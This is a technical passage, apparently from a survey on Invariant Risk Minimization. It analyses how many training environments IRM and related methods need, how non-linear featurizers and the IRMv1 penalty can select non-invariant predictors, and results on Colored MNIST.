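Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A linear featurizer outputs $Az_c+Bz_e$, where $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and it ignores the non-invariant features if $B=0$. Given the label, the covariance of its output in environment $e$ is $\sigma_c^2AA^\top+\sigma_e^2BB^\top$. The best final coefficients $\beta$ satisfy

$$(\sigma_c^2AA^\top+\sigma_e^2BB^\top)\,\beta=2(A\mu_c+B\mu_e).$$

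If the featurizer is feasible, the same $\beta$ solves this equation in every training environment. When all environments have the same variance, the left side is also the same everywhere. Subtracting the equations for environments $i$ and $j$ then leaves

$$B(\mu_i-\mu_j)=0.$$

With $d_e+1$ environments in general position, the differences between the means span all $d_e$ dimensions, which forces $B=0$.

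By the theorem, if $E>d_e$ and the environments meet two non-degeneracy conditions, every feasible linear featurizer with a nonzero final classifier has $B=0$. Of the remaining feasible predictors, the one with the lowest average risk uses all the invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a better non-invariant predictor for $E\le d_e$, so they conclude that the optimal invariant predictor is the exact solution of IRM if and only if $E>d_e$.

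Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier shown that roughly $d-r+d/r$ environments are sufficient for observations with $d$ dimensions and a featurizer of rank $r$. With three invariant and six non-invariant features, $d=9$ and the ideal featurizer has $r=3$, so the formula gives nine environments instead of seven. The gap is much larger for images, because $d$ is the number of pixels. For a 28 by 28 pixel image and a featurizer of rank 10, the formula gives about 852, even if the image depends on only 100 non-invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the earlier theorem does not link the rank to IRM's objective or cover what happens with fewer environments.

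A threshold of $d_e+1$ environments is still demanding. The wildlife study by Beery and colleagues took its training pictures from ten cameras, which would be enough for only nine non-invariant features.

### When the variances differ

The subtraction argument fails if the variances differ, because the left side of the equation then changes between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a different argument. When there are more than $d_e$ environments, the mean of any environment $a$ is a weighted sum of $d_e$ others, $\mu_a=\sum_i\alpha_i\mu_i$. Their first condition is that these weights never add up to 1. Their second concerns the ratio

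$$r_a=\frac{\sigma_a^2-\sum_i\alpha_i\sigma_i^2}{1-\sum_i\alpha_i},$$

which must differ between at least two environments. Taking the same weighted sum of the equations for $\beta$ gives $r_a\,BB^\top\beta=v$, where $v=2A\mu_c-\sigma_c^2AA^\top\beta$ is the same in every environment. If two environments have different ratios, both $BB^\top\beta$ and $v$ must be zero. The original equation then reduces to $B\mu_e=0$ for every $e$, and so $B=0$.

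Rosenfeld and colleagues call the conditions mild and say that almost all environments meet them, but the condition on the ratios always fails in two cases. With equal variances, $r_a=\sigma_e^2$ everywhere, but the subtraction argument covers this case without the condition. With exactly $d_e+1$ environments, the means satisfy only one linear relation, which gives every environment the same ratio, whatever the variances are.

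The second case leaves a real gap. Take the three environments with means $(3,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(3,3)$, and let the background variance in the third be 2 instead of 1. Consider a featurizer that outputs the single number $4z_c+2\cdot\text{grass}+2\cdot\text{cloud}$:

| Environment | Mean for cows | Variance | Best coefficient | Error rate | Error rate after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,1)$, variance 1 | 12 | 24 | 1 | 0.7% | 79% |
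| $(1,3)$, variance 1 | 12 | 24 | 1 | 0.7% | 79% |
| $(3,3)$, variance 2 | 16 | 32 | 1 | 0.2% | 92% |

The best coefficient, twice the mean divided by the variance, is 1 in all three environments, so this predictor is feasible. It also has far lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM therefore still selects a non-invariant predictor, even with three environments and only two non-invariant features.

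A fourth environment with mean $(1,1)$ and variance 1 removes it, because its best coefficient there is 2/3. The ratios now differ too, so the theorem applies and excludes every other use of the background. When variances differ, the guarantee therefore needs at least $d_e+2$ environments instead of $d_e+1$, which makes little difference when $d_e$ is large.

### An experiment with six non-invariant features

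Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on data from their model with three invariant and six non-invariant features. They chose the parameters so that the invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy, while the non-invariant ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. They ran IRM five times, each with new environments. They tested the predictors on unseen environments from the same distribution, and on the same environments with the signs of the background means reversed.

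When the correlation reversed, IRM mostly failed as badly as ERM if it had six or fewer training environments. With more than six, it did much better and came close to the optimal invariant predictor.

Even in this simple setting, IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless Rosenfeld and colleagues carefully tuned the penalty's weight $\lambda$ and the learning rate. They kept the distribution of environments fixed and looked for one pair of values that worked reasonably well in all five runs. A developer with no shifted data would struggle to choose such values, because the ERM solution looks better on the training data. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the threshold than for IRM as a practical training method.

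### The environments also have to be different enough

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so a third mean anywhere off the line through the first two is enough. On a finite sample, how far off it lies matters. If the third environment has mean $(2.1,2.1)$ instead of $(3,3)$, the mean of $p^\top z_e$ differs from its earlier value by 0.14 instead of 1.41. Detecting a difference a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many pictures.

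Zhou and colleagues prove a similar scaling for a related model with a continuous target. To identify the invariant directions, they require the matrix $\mathcal F$ of differences between environments to have full rank. This takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $k$ the number of invariant directions, which is again one more than the number of non-invariant dimensions. They note that fewer can be enough if the non-invariant variation has a simpler structure.

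They then derive a critical number of examples per environment,

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much the environments shift individual non-invariant features. With fewer than half this number, no method can push the worst-case error in the recovered directions below a fixed constant. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the number of examples needed. The formula assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ is at least proportional to $\gamma^2$. Otherwise that eigenvalue takes the place of $\gamma^2$. It is 4 with the third environment at $(3,3)$ and 0.04 with the third at $(2.1,2.1)$, which gives the same factor of a hundred.

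In synthetic tests by Zhou and colleagues, a typical problem had four environments and 20 inputs, four of them invariant. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected inputs from 20%, about what a random choice would achieve, to 100%. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%. They conclude that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

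The amount of data also mattered on a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images in total, IRM reached 72% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 69% for ERM and 82% for a network trained on grey images. With 2,000 images, IRM reached 91%, ERM 90% and the grey-image network 93%. IRM's advantage over ERM was therefore small at both sizes. Because colour was removed from the grey images by hand, the gap between IRM and the grey-image network only roughly measures how hard it is to learn that colour should be ignored.

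Even with diverse environments and enough data, the search may still be slow, as in the hard problems that Zhou and colleagues construct. In their synthetic tests, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. They also list structures that make fast recovery possible. In one, the eigenvalues of a matrix of differences between environments clearly separate the invariant directions from the rest.

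### Comparing the features themselves

IRM checks only whether the best classifier on the features stays the same across environments. Other methods compare the distribution of the features given the label, and some need far fewer environments.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposes two such methods for the linear normal model. The first, ISR-Mean, averages the pictures of cows in each environment and finds the directions in which these averages do not vary. In the model, those are exactly the invariant directions once there are $d_e+1$ environments in general position. An ordinary linear classifier trained on these directions is then the optimal invariant predictor. ISR-Mean needs as many environments as IRM does when the variances are equal, but it requires no condition on the variances. It also replaces IRM's difficult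 optimization with an eigenvalue calculation, which cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

The second method, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments, provided their background variances differ. It subtracts one environment's covariance matrix for cow pictures from the other's. The animal's contribution cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta\Sigma=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top.$$

Here $B$ is the matrix that mixes the non-invariant features into the observation. The method keeps only the directions in which $\Delta\Sigma$ is zero, because they carry no background information.

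In the earlier two-environment example with background variances of 1 and 2, IRM allows a background mixture, but ISR-Cov excludes it because the mixture's variance changes between environments. IRM therefore needs as many environments as it does partly because its constraint does not use this change. When all variances are equal, however, no method can exclude the mixture of grass and cloud from the first two environments alone without further assumptions.

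ISR-Cov needs fewer environments because it makes stronger assumptions about both invariant and background features. If an invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in one environment and mean 2 and variance 2 in another, its best coefficient is 2 in both. IRM would accept this feature, but ISR-Cov would treat it as background because its variance changes. And if cloud is the only feature whose variance changes, ISR-Cov cannot tell grass from the animal. Both ISR methods also need to know the number of invariant features.

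Wang and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic problems with five invariant features, five non-invariant features, and between two and ten environments. In the problems closest to the normal model, where the variances were equal, their methods matched the optimal invariant predictor with six or more environments, while IRM needed more. When the variances differed, ISR-Cov matched the optimal predictor with two or more environments, and the other methods did about as well as before.

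With more than two classes, each environment supplies more averages to compare. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that about $d_e/k+1$ environments are enough for a task with $k$ classes. With 100 non-invariant features and ten classes, that is about 11 environments instead of 101. This reduction requires the classes to provide separate information. In the normal model, the camel averages mirror the cow averages, so they add no information. Regression again requires $d_e+1$ environments.

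### Logarithmically many environments

Chen and colleagues allow the non-invariant features to have any covariance matrix, as long as it includes a random component drawn separately for each environment. They show that a number of environments that grows with the logarithm of $d_e$ is then enough. Their method, *Iterative Feature Matching*, divides the environments into groups. On the first group, it finds the largest set of directions in which the features' covariance, given the label, is the same in every environment. It then discards the other directions and repeats the search on the next group, until only as many directions remain as there are invariant features.

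Some non-invariant directions can match by chance within one group of environments. They are unlikely to match again in a fresh group, because its random components are independent of the earlier ones. Each round therefore removes at least about half of the remaining non-invariant dimensions with high probability. If there are 1,024 such dimensions at the start, ten halvings leave one, and an eleventh round removes it. The number of environments needed per round includes further logarithmic factors.

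When $E\le d_e$, IRM can fail under these assumptions, and ERM also fails if it fits the training data well enough. With a single invariant feature of mean 1 and variance 1, and background variances of at least 1, any linear classifier that is at least 97.7% accurate in every training environment is wrong at least half the time after the background is reversed. A classifier can be that accurate only if the background contributes at least as much to its average score as the animal does, so reversing the background cancels or outweighs the animal's contribution.

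Chen and colleagues tested the method on normally distributed data with three invariant and 32 non-invariant features, using between three and 15 environments. It had the highest test accuracy of the methods they compared for the same number of environments. They say a simpler algorithm would need only a constant number of environments under their assumptions, but they consider it extremely brittle. On handwritten digits with added noise, their method's matching step did not extract features that predict the label, so they tested only a modified version that trains the matching and the classifier together.

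### Why two environments can be enough for discrete data

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST needs only two environments, and Kamath and colleagues explain why. They consider families of environments that depend on a parameter $\theta$, such as the colour's error rate. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and all probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, meaning that they equal a power series around every point. Then almost any two training environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family, provided the final classifier can be any function.

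For a single featurizer, the average label given the features is also an analytic function of $\theta$. If this function is not constant, it takes the same value at two randomly chosen points with probability zero. A finite set of inputs allows only finitely many essentially different featurizers, so the probability that any of them has a non-constant average that matches at both points is still zero. The example with two coloured patches, whose error rates are swapped between environments, is one of the rare exceptions.

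This argument fails for the normal model because it has infinitely many featurizers. Any particular mixture of grass and cloud fails the test in almost every pair of environments, but almost every pair has some mixture that passes. The result of Kamath and colleagues requires a continuous range of training environments when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

The assumption that the probabilities are analytic also matters. If they are only continuous in $\theta$, the relation between features and label can stay constant over part of the range and change elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues construct a family in which $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1. Even training on every value below ¼ does not identify the right invariances.

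### When several predictors are invariant

IRM may not find the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk even when every invariance is identified. In the earlier task of Kamath and colleagues, for example, two features are invariant separately but not together. The first feature, $X_1$, takes the values $-1$, 0 and 1 with equal probability. The second, $X_2$, is 0 with probability $\tfrac13+2\theta$ and otherwise $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone.

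Almost any two environments are enough to identify these invariances, so IRM has to choose between $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$. The labels are $\pm1$, so the halved square loss of either predictor is $\tfrac12(1-0.09\,\mathbb E[X^2])$, where $X$ is the feature it uses. The first feature has $\mathbb E[X_1^2]=\tfrac23$, so the loss is always 0.47. The second has $\mathbb E[X_2^2]=\tfrac23-2\theta$, so the loss is $0.47+0.09\,\theta$.

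If $\theta=-0.1$ in training, the second predictor has a loss of 0.461 and IRM selects it. As $\theta$ approaches its upper limit of $\tfrac13$, $X_2$ is almost always 0 and the predictor's loss rises to 0.5, the same as if it always predicted 0. Adding more training environments with negative $\theta$ does not change IRM's choice. IRM selects the first predictor only if the average $\theta$ in training is positive.

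A stricter constraint would require the joint distribution of the features and the label to be the same in every environment. In this case, only $0.3X_1$ and constant predictions would meet it. But Kamath and colleagues point out that no informative predictor can meet this constraint when the label frequencies differ between environments, for example when one country has more camels.

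## What changes with non-linear models and a penalty in place of the constraint?

A linear featurizer has to use the same weights on grass and cloud for every picture, so each new environment narrows the choice until only zero weights remain. A neural network can ignore the background in pictures that resemble its training data and use it in all others. Developers also replace the exact constraint with IRMv1's penalty, which allows small violations. Rosenfeld and colleagues combine these two facts in a theorem about non-linear models. Separately, Kamath and colleagues found that some non-invariant predictors have an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero.

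### A featurizer that ignores the background only near the training data

The construction places one ball around each training mean $\mu_e$ and another around $-\mu_e$, since the cows of an environment cluster around the first point and its camels around the second. Each ball has radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\,\sigma_e^2\,d_e}$ for some number $\epsilon>1$. The featurizer is

$$\Phi(x)=\begin{cases}(z_c,\,0) & \text{if } z_e \text{ lies in one of the balls,}\\ (z_c,\,z_e) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

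The final classifier keeps the coefficients ERM would choose for both kinds of feature. Inside the balls the background input is zero, so the classifier makes the same prediction as the optimal invariant predictor, while outside them it makes the same prediction as ERM.

Suppose there are 100 background features with variance 1, and take $\epsilon=2$. An observation typically lies at a distance of about 10 from its mean, and the balls have radius 14.1. Let $p$ be the share of the training distribution outside the balls. Rosenfeld and colleagues bound it by

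$$p\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)=e^{-12.5}\approx3.7\times10^{-6},$$

or one picture in 270,000. The bound is loose. The exact probability that an observation lies this far from its own mean is about $1.2\times10^{-8}$.

More environments do not remove this predictor, since each one only adds two more balls.

### Why the penalty does not exclude it

The predictor makes the best use of its features on pictures inside the balls, so those pictures contribute nothing to the gradient that the penalty squares. The rare pictures outside the balls contribute an amount proportional to $p$, so the penalty is of order $p^2$. The reduction in risk comes from the same rare pictures, where ERM's predictions are better than the invariant ones, and is of order $p$. For any fixed penalty weight, the reduction in risk therefore outweighs the weighted penalty when $p$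 is small enough.

To see the sizes, suppose each of the 100 background features has a mean of about 1 in every training environment, and the single invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1. Outside the balls ERM has almost no log loss, while the optimal invariant predictor loses about 0.36 nats per picture. The gain is then $0.36\,p$, and the squared gradient is at most about $300\,p^2$. The constructed predictor has a lower penalised objective than the optimal invariant predictor whenever

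$$\lambda<\frac{0.36\,p}{300\,p^2}=\frac{0.0012}{p}.$$

With $p=1.2\times10^{-8}$, this covers every penalty weight $\lambda$ up to about 100,000. The random search that Arjovsky and colleagues used on Colored MNIST sampled $\lambda$ between 100 and a million. The exact constraint would rule out the predictor because the predictor's gradient is small but not zero.

The theorem has limited implications for training, because with these numbers the two predictors differ in risk by only about $4\times10^{-9}$ nats, far too little to detect in a training run. The objective is therefore nearly the same for both, and the network's architecture and the training algorithm determine which one is learned.

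One variant of the penalty does not fix this problem. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a result by Lai and Wang that IRM's penalty resembles the squared form of total variation, which measures how much a function fluctuates. Lai and Wang propose a version that averages the absolute size of the gradient and then squares the average. A gradient of order $p$ still gives a penalty of only order $p^2$ under this version, whereas an unsquared penalty would be of order $p$, like the gain.

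### How far the new environment has to be

The predictor does harm only where new pictures fall outside the balls. With all variances equal to 1, the theorem requires the background mean $\mu_{E+1}$ of the new environment to satisfy

$$\|\mu_{E+1}-y\,\mu_e\|\ \ge\ (\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}\qquad\text{for every training environment } e \text{ and } y=\pm1,$$

for some $\delta>0$. The predictor then matches ERM on at least a share $1-q$ of the new pictures, where

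$$q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}.$$

Two further conditions make the error rate exceed $0.975-q$. First, ERM's background coefficients must work reasonably well in each training environment, giving an average background score of at least $1-\gamma$ times what that environment's own best coefficients would give. Second, the new mean must be a reversed combination of the training means, $\mu_{E+1}=-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$, that is strong enough:

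$$\sum_e\alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2+|\beta_0|/2+\sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of ERM's score given the label. The proof also requires the weights $\alpha_e$ to be nonnegative. In the example, all training means are close to one vector of length 10 and the right side is about 21, so a reversal at little more than a fifth of the original strength is enough.

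The separation condition is harder to meet. If the new environment exactly reverses a training environment, its cows lie around $-\mu_e$ and its camels around $\mu_e$. Both groups are still inside the balls, so the predictor ignores the background and keeps the invariant error rate. Rosenfeld and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that reversed correlations lead to almost zero accuracy, but this holds only if the reversed means also lie far from all the training means. To meet that condition in the example, the background would have to reverse and become stronger, or change in other directions as well.

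How much stronger depends on how one bounds $q$. With ten training environments and $\delta=3$, the formula gives $q\approx0.0005$ and requires a distance of 44, so the reversed background would have to be 5.4 times as strong as in training. This distance is larger than necessary. The proof encloses each ball in a half-space and measures the distance to it along one direction, where a normal distribution has variance $\sigma^2$, but it uses $\sigma^2 d_e$. With the correct variance, a distance of about 18 gives nearly the same $q$, and the reversed background would need only 2.8 times its training strength. The proof also uses $e^{-\delta^2}$ in its tail bound where a normal distribution needs $e^{-\delta^2/2}$. This second error alone would make $q$ too small, but the extra factor of $d_e$ offsets it whenever there are at least two background features, so the stated $q$ remains valid.

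Even 18 is larger than necessary, because the half-space argument ignores most of the noise in a new observation. If the new mean is at distance $D$ from a training mean, the squared distance of a new observation from that training mean is about $D^2+100$. The squared radius of the ball is 200, so most new observations fall outside once $D$ exceeds 10. At $D=14$, well under one in a thousand falls inside.

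Ordinary new environments can be that far away. If each background mean is drawn independently with variance 1 per feature, two means in 100 dimensions are about 14 apart. For such environments, the constructed predictor is the same as the ERM predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM gives no real improvement over ERM unless the training environments roughly cover the space of possible environments. When they do, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do just as well.

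### Does the theorem need environments that barely overlap?

Kamath and colleagues object that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the featurizer memorise the training environments. The construction requires the test environment to be separate from all the training environments, but the training environments can overlap each other, and in the example above they nearly coincide.

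This rules out many tasks. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, every environment contains the same four inputs in different proportions, so a featurizer that ignores colour on the training inputs also ignores it on the test inputs. Photographs may be more like the four inputs or more like the distant balls, depending on the shift. Photographs from a new country may show familiar scenery with different animals, or scenery that appears in no training picture.

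*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which IRM does have an advantage. Under covariate shift, the label has the same relation to the whole input in every environment, and only the mix of inputs changes. ERM and IRM then have the same solution given unlimited data, and they need similar amounts of data to approach it. But when a hidden common cause links the background to the label, or the label influences the background, ERM keeps using the background however much data it has, while IRM can come close to the invariant predictor.

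Their guarantee for the second situation replaces the exact constraint with a slack $s$, the largest average squared gradient they allow. With on the order of $1/s^2$ examples, IRM's solution is within a distance of order $\sqrt s$ of the desired predictor, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. The guarantee covers data generated by linear or polynomial equations and requires on the order of $n^k$ environments, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $k$ is the degree of the polynomial. For 100 inputs and degree 2, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

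This result is compatible with the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. A polynomial that is zero throughout a ball is zero everywhere, so a polynomial featurizer cannot drop the background inside the balls and keep it outside. This kind of smoothness limits a featurizer somewhat as linearity does. A network with ordinary piecewise-linear units does not have this limit, because it can be exactly zero in one region and nonzero in another.

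Ahuja, Wang and their coauthors also built variants of Colored MNIST for the two situations. When biased selection of the pictures created the link between colour and label, neither IRM nor ERM did better than the other. In the original task and two variants with hidden common causes, IRM did much better than ERM on shifted data, and more data did not help ERM.

The theorem also doesn't establish which solution gradient descent finds. To implement the construction, a network would have to learn where the training backgrounds lie, suppress the background there, and retain a working background classifier for pictures that almost never appear in training. The objective barely favors or discourages this solution, and a network may well behave unpredictably on backgrounds far from its training data for other reasons. Rosenfeld and colleagues report a training experiment only for the linear case,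 so their evidence for the non-linear case is the existence proof.

### Non-invariant predictors with zero penalty

The failure that Kamath and colleagues describe comes from the difference between two versions of the constraint, and it can occur without distant environments or a non-linear featurizer. Exact IRM allows any function as the final classifier, while IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would lower the risk. The *linear form* of IRM is the condition that IRMv1's penalty is zero, which is the limit of IRMv1 as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

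For the square loss, exact IRM requires the average label among pictures with prediction $v$ to be $v$, for every value of $v$ and in every environment. The linear form requires only $\mathbb E[f(X)(f(X)-Y)]=0$, an average over all the predictions, so predictions that are too confident can offset others that are not confident enough.

This happens in their second two-bit task, where the digit is wrong 10% of the time and the colour 20% or 25%. Exact IRM finds the invariant predictor, which outputs 0.8 in the direction of the digit. The linear form selects a predictor that outputs 0.956 when digit and colour agree and 0.294, still in the direction of the digit, when they conflict. The right outputs depend on the environment:

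| Colour wrong | Share of pictures where the bits agree | Average label if they agree (prediction 0.956) | Average label if they conflict (prediction 0.294) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 18% | 0 | 0.976 |

In the first row, the predictor is slightly too confident on 74% of the pictures and not confident enough on the other 26%. The first group contributes $0.74\times0.956\times(0.956-0.946)\approx0.007$ to the average, and the second contributes $-0.007$. The two contributions cancel in every row, even the last, where both predictions are badly wrong.

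Adding more environments of this kind cannot rule out the predictor. The gradient for an environment is a linear function of the colour's error rate, because changing that rate only changes the proportions of a fixed set of cases. If the gradient is zero at two error rates, it is zero at all of them. So two environments determine which predictors the linear form accepts in this family, and these include some that are not invariant.

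### When the linear form selects the wrong predictor

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out the solutions in closed form. Let $a$ be the average product of the digit bit and the label, which is 0.8 if the digit is wrong 10% of the time, and let $b_e$ be the same average for colour in environment $e$. For a predictor $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the condition is

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e=w_1a+w_2b_e.$$

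Subtracting the equations for two environments leaves $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. Either $w_2=0$, which gives the invariant predictor or a constant zero, or

$$w_1=\frac1{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac1{4a^2}}.$$

The second kind of solution exists only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, meaning the digit predicts the wrong label less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. The original Colored MNIST task has 25% digit noise, which is too much for this solution to exist, so the linear form works there.

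Comparing the losses of the two kinds of solution shows when the linear form selects colour. This happens if the average $b$ of the colour correlations in training satisfies

$$b>a\sqrt{2a^2-1}.$$

For $a=0.8$ the right side is 0.42, so the colour must be wrong less than about 29% of the time on average. With the colour rates of 20% and 25%, the linear form selects the colour-dependent predictor when the digit noise is between about 7.8% and 14.6%. Below that range, the digit is reliable enough that the invariant predictor has the lower loss.

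In the training environments, the selected predictor has halved square losses of 0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.18 for the invariant predictor. When the colour is wrong 90% of the time, the selected predictor's loss is 0.38, higher than ERM's loss of about 0.30, so the method designed to ignore colour relies on it more than ERM does. As $\lambda$ increases from zero, the solution of IRMv1 moves smoothly from ERM to the linear form, and the weight on colour rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

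The formulas imply $w_1\ge|w_2|$, so the decision always follows the digit and, as with ERM on this task, only the confidence gets worse. The same happens with the logistic loss. With 5% digit noise and colour noise of 10% and 20%, the invariant predictor assigns a probability of 95% to the label the digit indicates. The linear form assigns 99.3% if the colour agrees and 71% if it does not.

Letting the final classifier combine several features linearly does not solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues prove that the constraint still accepts exactly the same predictors, because a featurizer can always copy its single output into several coordinates. The problem does not affect the linear guarantees of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because they use the normal model, where the log-odds are a linear function of any linear features. The best linear classifier on those features is then the best classifier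 of any kind, so the two versions of the constraint are equivalent.

### Networks on Colored MNIST

Kamath and colleagues checked whether trained networks fail in the same way. They used the fully connected network from Arjovsky and colleagues with the square loss, and ran each method 100 times, each time with random settings and a random data split.

On the original task, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, though not as low as the optimal invariant predictor. On the task with 10% digit noise, the two methods had about the same test loss, although the exact solutions suggest that IRMv1 would do worse. On this task, the network with the best training objective for each method did about as well as always predicting 0.

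One possible reason is that a network receives digit and colour mixed in the same pixels. In another test, the researchers gave the network one branch for the grey image and another for the colour, which brings it closer to the two-bit model. The failure then became more apparent, and it was clearest when they also swapped the roles, making colour the stable feature and the digit the unstable one. With the logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, the failure was generally harder to see. The experiments therefore support the two-bit analysis as an explanation of what IRMv1's objective rewards, but the size of the effect in a network depends on the architecture and the loss.

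### Finite samples and the penalty weight

Chance differences between samples make even the invariant predictor fail the exact constraint. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which the digit predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and the colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these exact rates, both IRM and its linear form find the invariant predictor. They then change the digit rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the colour rates to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%, which are normal deviations with several thousand pictures per environment. With the changed rates, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfies the linear form.

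IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such deviations. In this example, its solutions for the exact and altered rates are similar when $\lambda$ is small, but as $\lambda$ grows, the solution for the altered rates suddenly becomes the zero predictor. The result stays close to ERM if $\lambda$ is too small, and the classifier can become uninformative if $\lambda$ is too large. Kamath and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ should grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, but they know of no principled way to choose it. They also propose relaxing exact IRM so that the shared classifier only has to come within a small margin of the best risk in each environment, but how to implement this is an open problem.

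The timing of the penalty also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues train their networks with a penalty weight of 1 at first and switch to the large value after 50 to 250 of the 501 training steps. Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose runs were unstable, cite Krueger and colleagues' finding that good performance requires setting $\lambda$ to specific values at exactly the right time. Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on data that included the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown shift could not do.

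### Later analyses of IRMv1

The penalty also becomes uninformative when a network fits its training data very well. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that if the total training risk is at most $\rho$, then in each training environment

$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2\le2L\rho,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The reason is simple. If the gradient is $g$, a step of length $g/L$ downhill lowers the risk by at least $g^2/(2L)$, and a risk cannot fall below zero. With $L=1$ and a training risk of 0.001, the squared gradient is at most 0.002, whichever features the network uses. A large $\lambda$ can still make such a value matter, but the penalty vanishes as the risk approaches zero. A network that has memorised its training set therefore satisfies the condition even if it relies on the background for every new picture.

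In clear photographs, the animal determines the label, so a classifier can reach a risk near zero without memorising. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for linear classifiers, invariance alone is not enough to generalise to shifted data in such tasks, even under strong restrictions on how the data may shift.

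Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, examine what a finite penalty weight does to a non-invariant feature that the model already uses only a little. In their simplest model, the weight on a feature is a product $v=w\theta$ of weights from two layers. A penalty can act on $w^2$, which is of second order, or on $v^2=w^2\theta^2$, which is of fourth order. With weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ on the two kinds of penalty, training settles at

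$$|v|=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\kappa(\kappa+\lambda_2 s)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4 s}.$$

In this formula, $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $s$ measures how much it varies between environments, $m$ is the curvature of the loss, and $\kappa$ is the weight decay. In an example with $a=0.5$, $\kappa=0.1$ and $m=s=1$, $|v|$ is 0.4 without a penalty. A second-order penalty removes the feature completely at $\lambda_2=2.4$. A fourth-order penalty with $\lambda_4=9$ reduces $|v|$ to 0.04, and no finite $\lambda_4$ reduces it to zero.

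IRMv1's penalty is fourth-order. For a single feature with the square loss, the gradient it squares is $v(mv-a_e)$, where $a_e$ is the value of $a$ in environment $e$, so the penalty's lowest-order term is $a_e^2w^2\theta^2$. In this model, a larger $\lambda$ therefore weakens a non-invariant feature without removing it. This calculation applies to features whose weight is already small. In the two-bit task with 10% digit noise, where the weight on colour starts at 0.25, raising $\lambda$ increases that weight.

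## Which other objectives or data remove the preference?

IRMv1's penalty is one way to make training prefer the invariant predictor. Other objectives combine the training risks differently, and a simple argument rules out many of them. Suppose an objective depends only on the risks in the training environments,

$$J(f)=G\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^E(f)\big),$$

and $G$ increases whenever all the risks increase. If $f$ has a lower risk than $g$ in every training environment, then $J(f)<J(g)$.

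If one predictor has lower risk than another in every training environment, it also has a lower average risk, a lower weighted average for any positive weights, and a lower maximum risk. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the colour rule beats the digit rule in both training environments, so it has the lower average error rate (15% against 25%) and the lower maximum (20% against 25%). No positive weights on the two environments can reverse this order.

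The argument also applies to choosing settings. A developer who picks the penalty weight $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out pictures from the training environments is using an objective of this kind, and will tend to pick a $\lambda$ that lets the classifier keep using colour.

An objective can favour the digit over the colour only if it improves when some risk gets worse or uses something other than the risks, such as IRM's gradients or the feature distributions that subspace recovery compares. The alternative is to change the data so that the colour rule no longer has lower risk than the digit rule in every training environment.

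### Training on the worst environment

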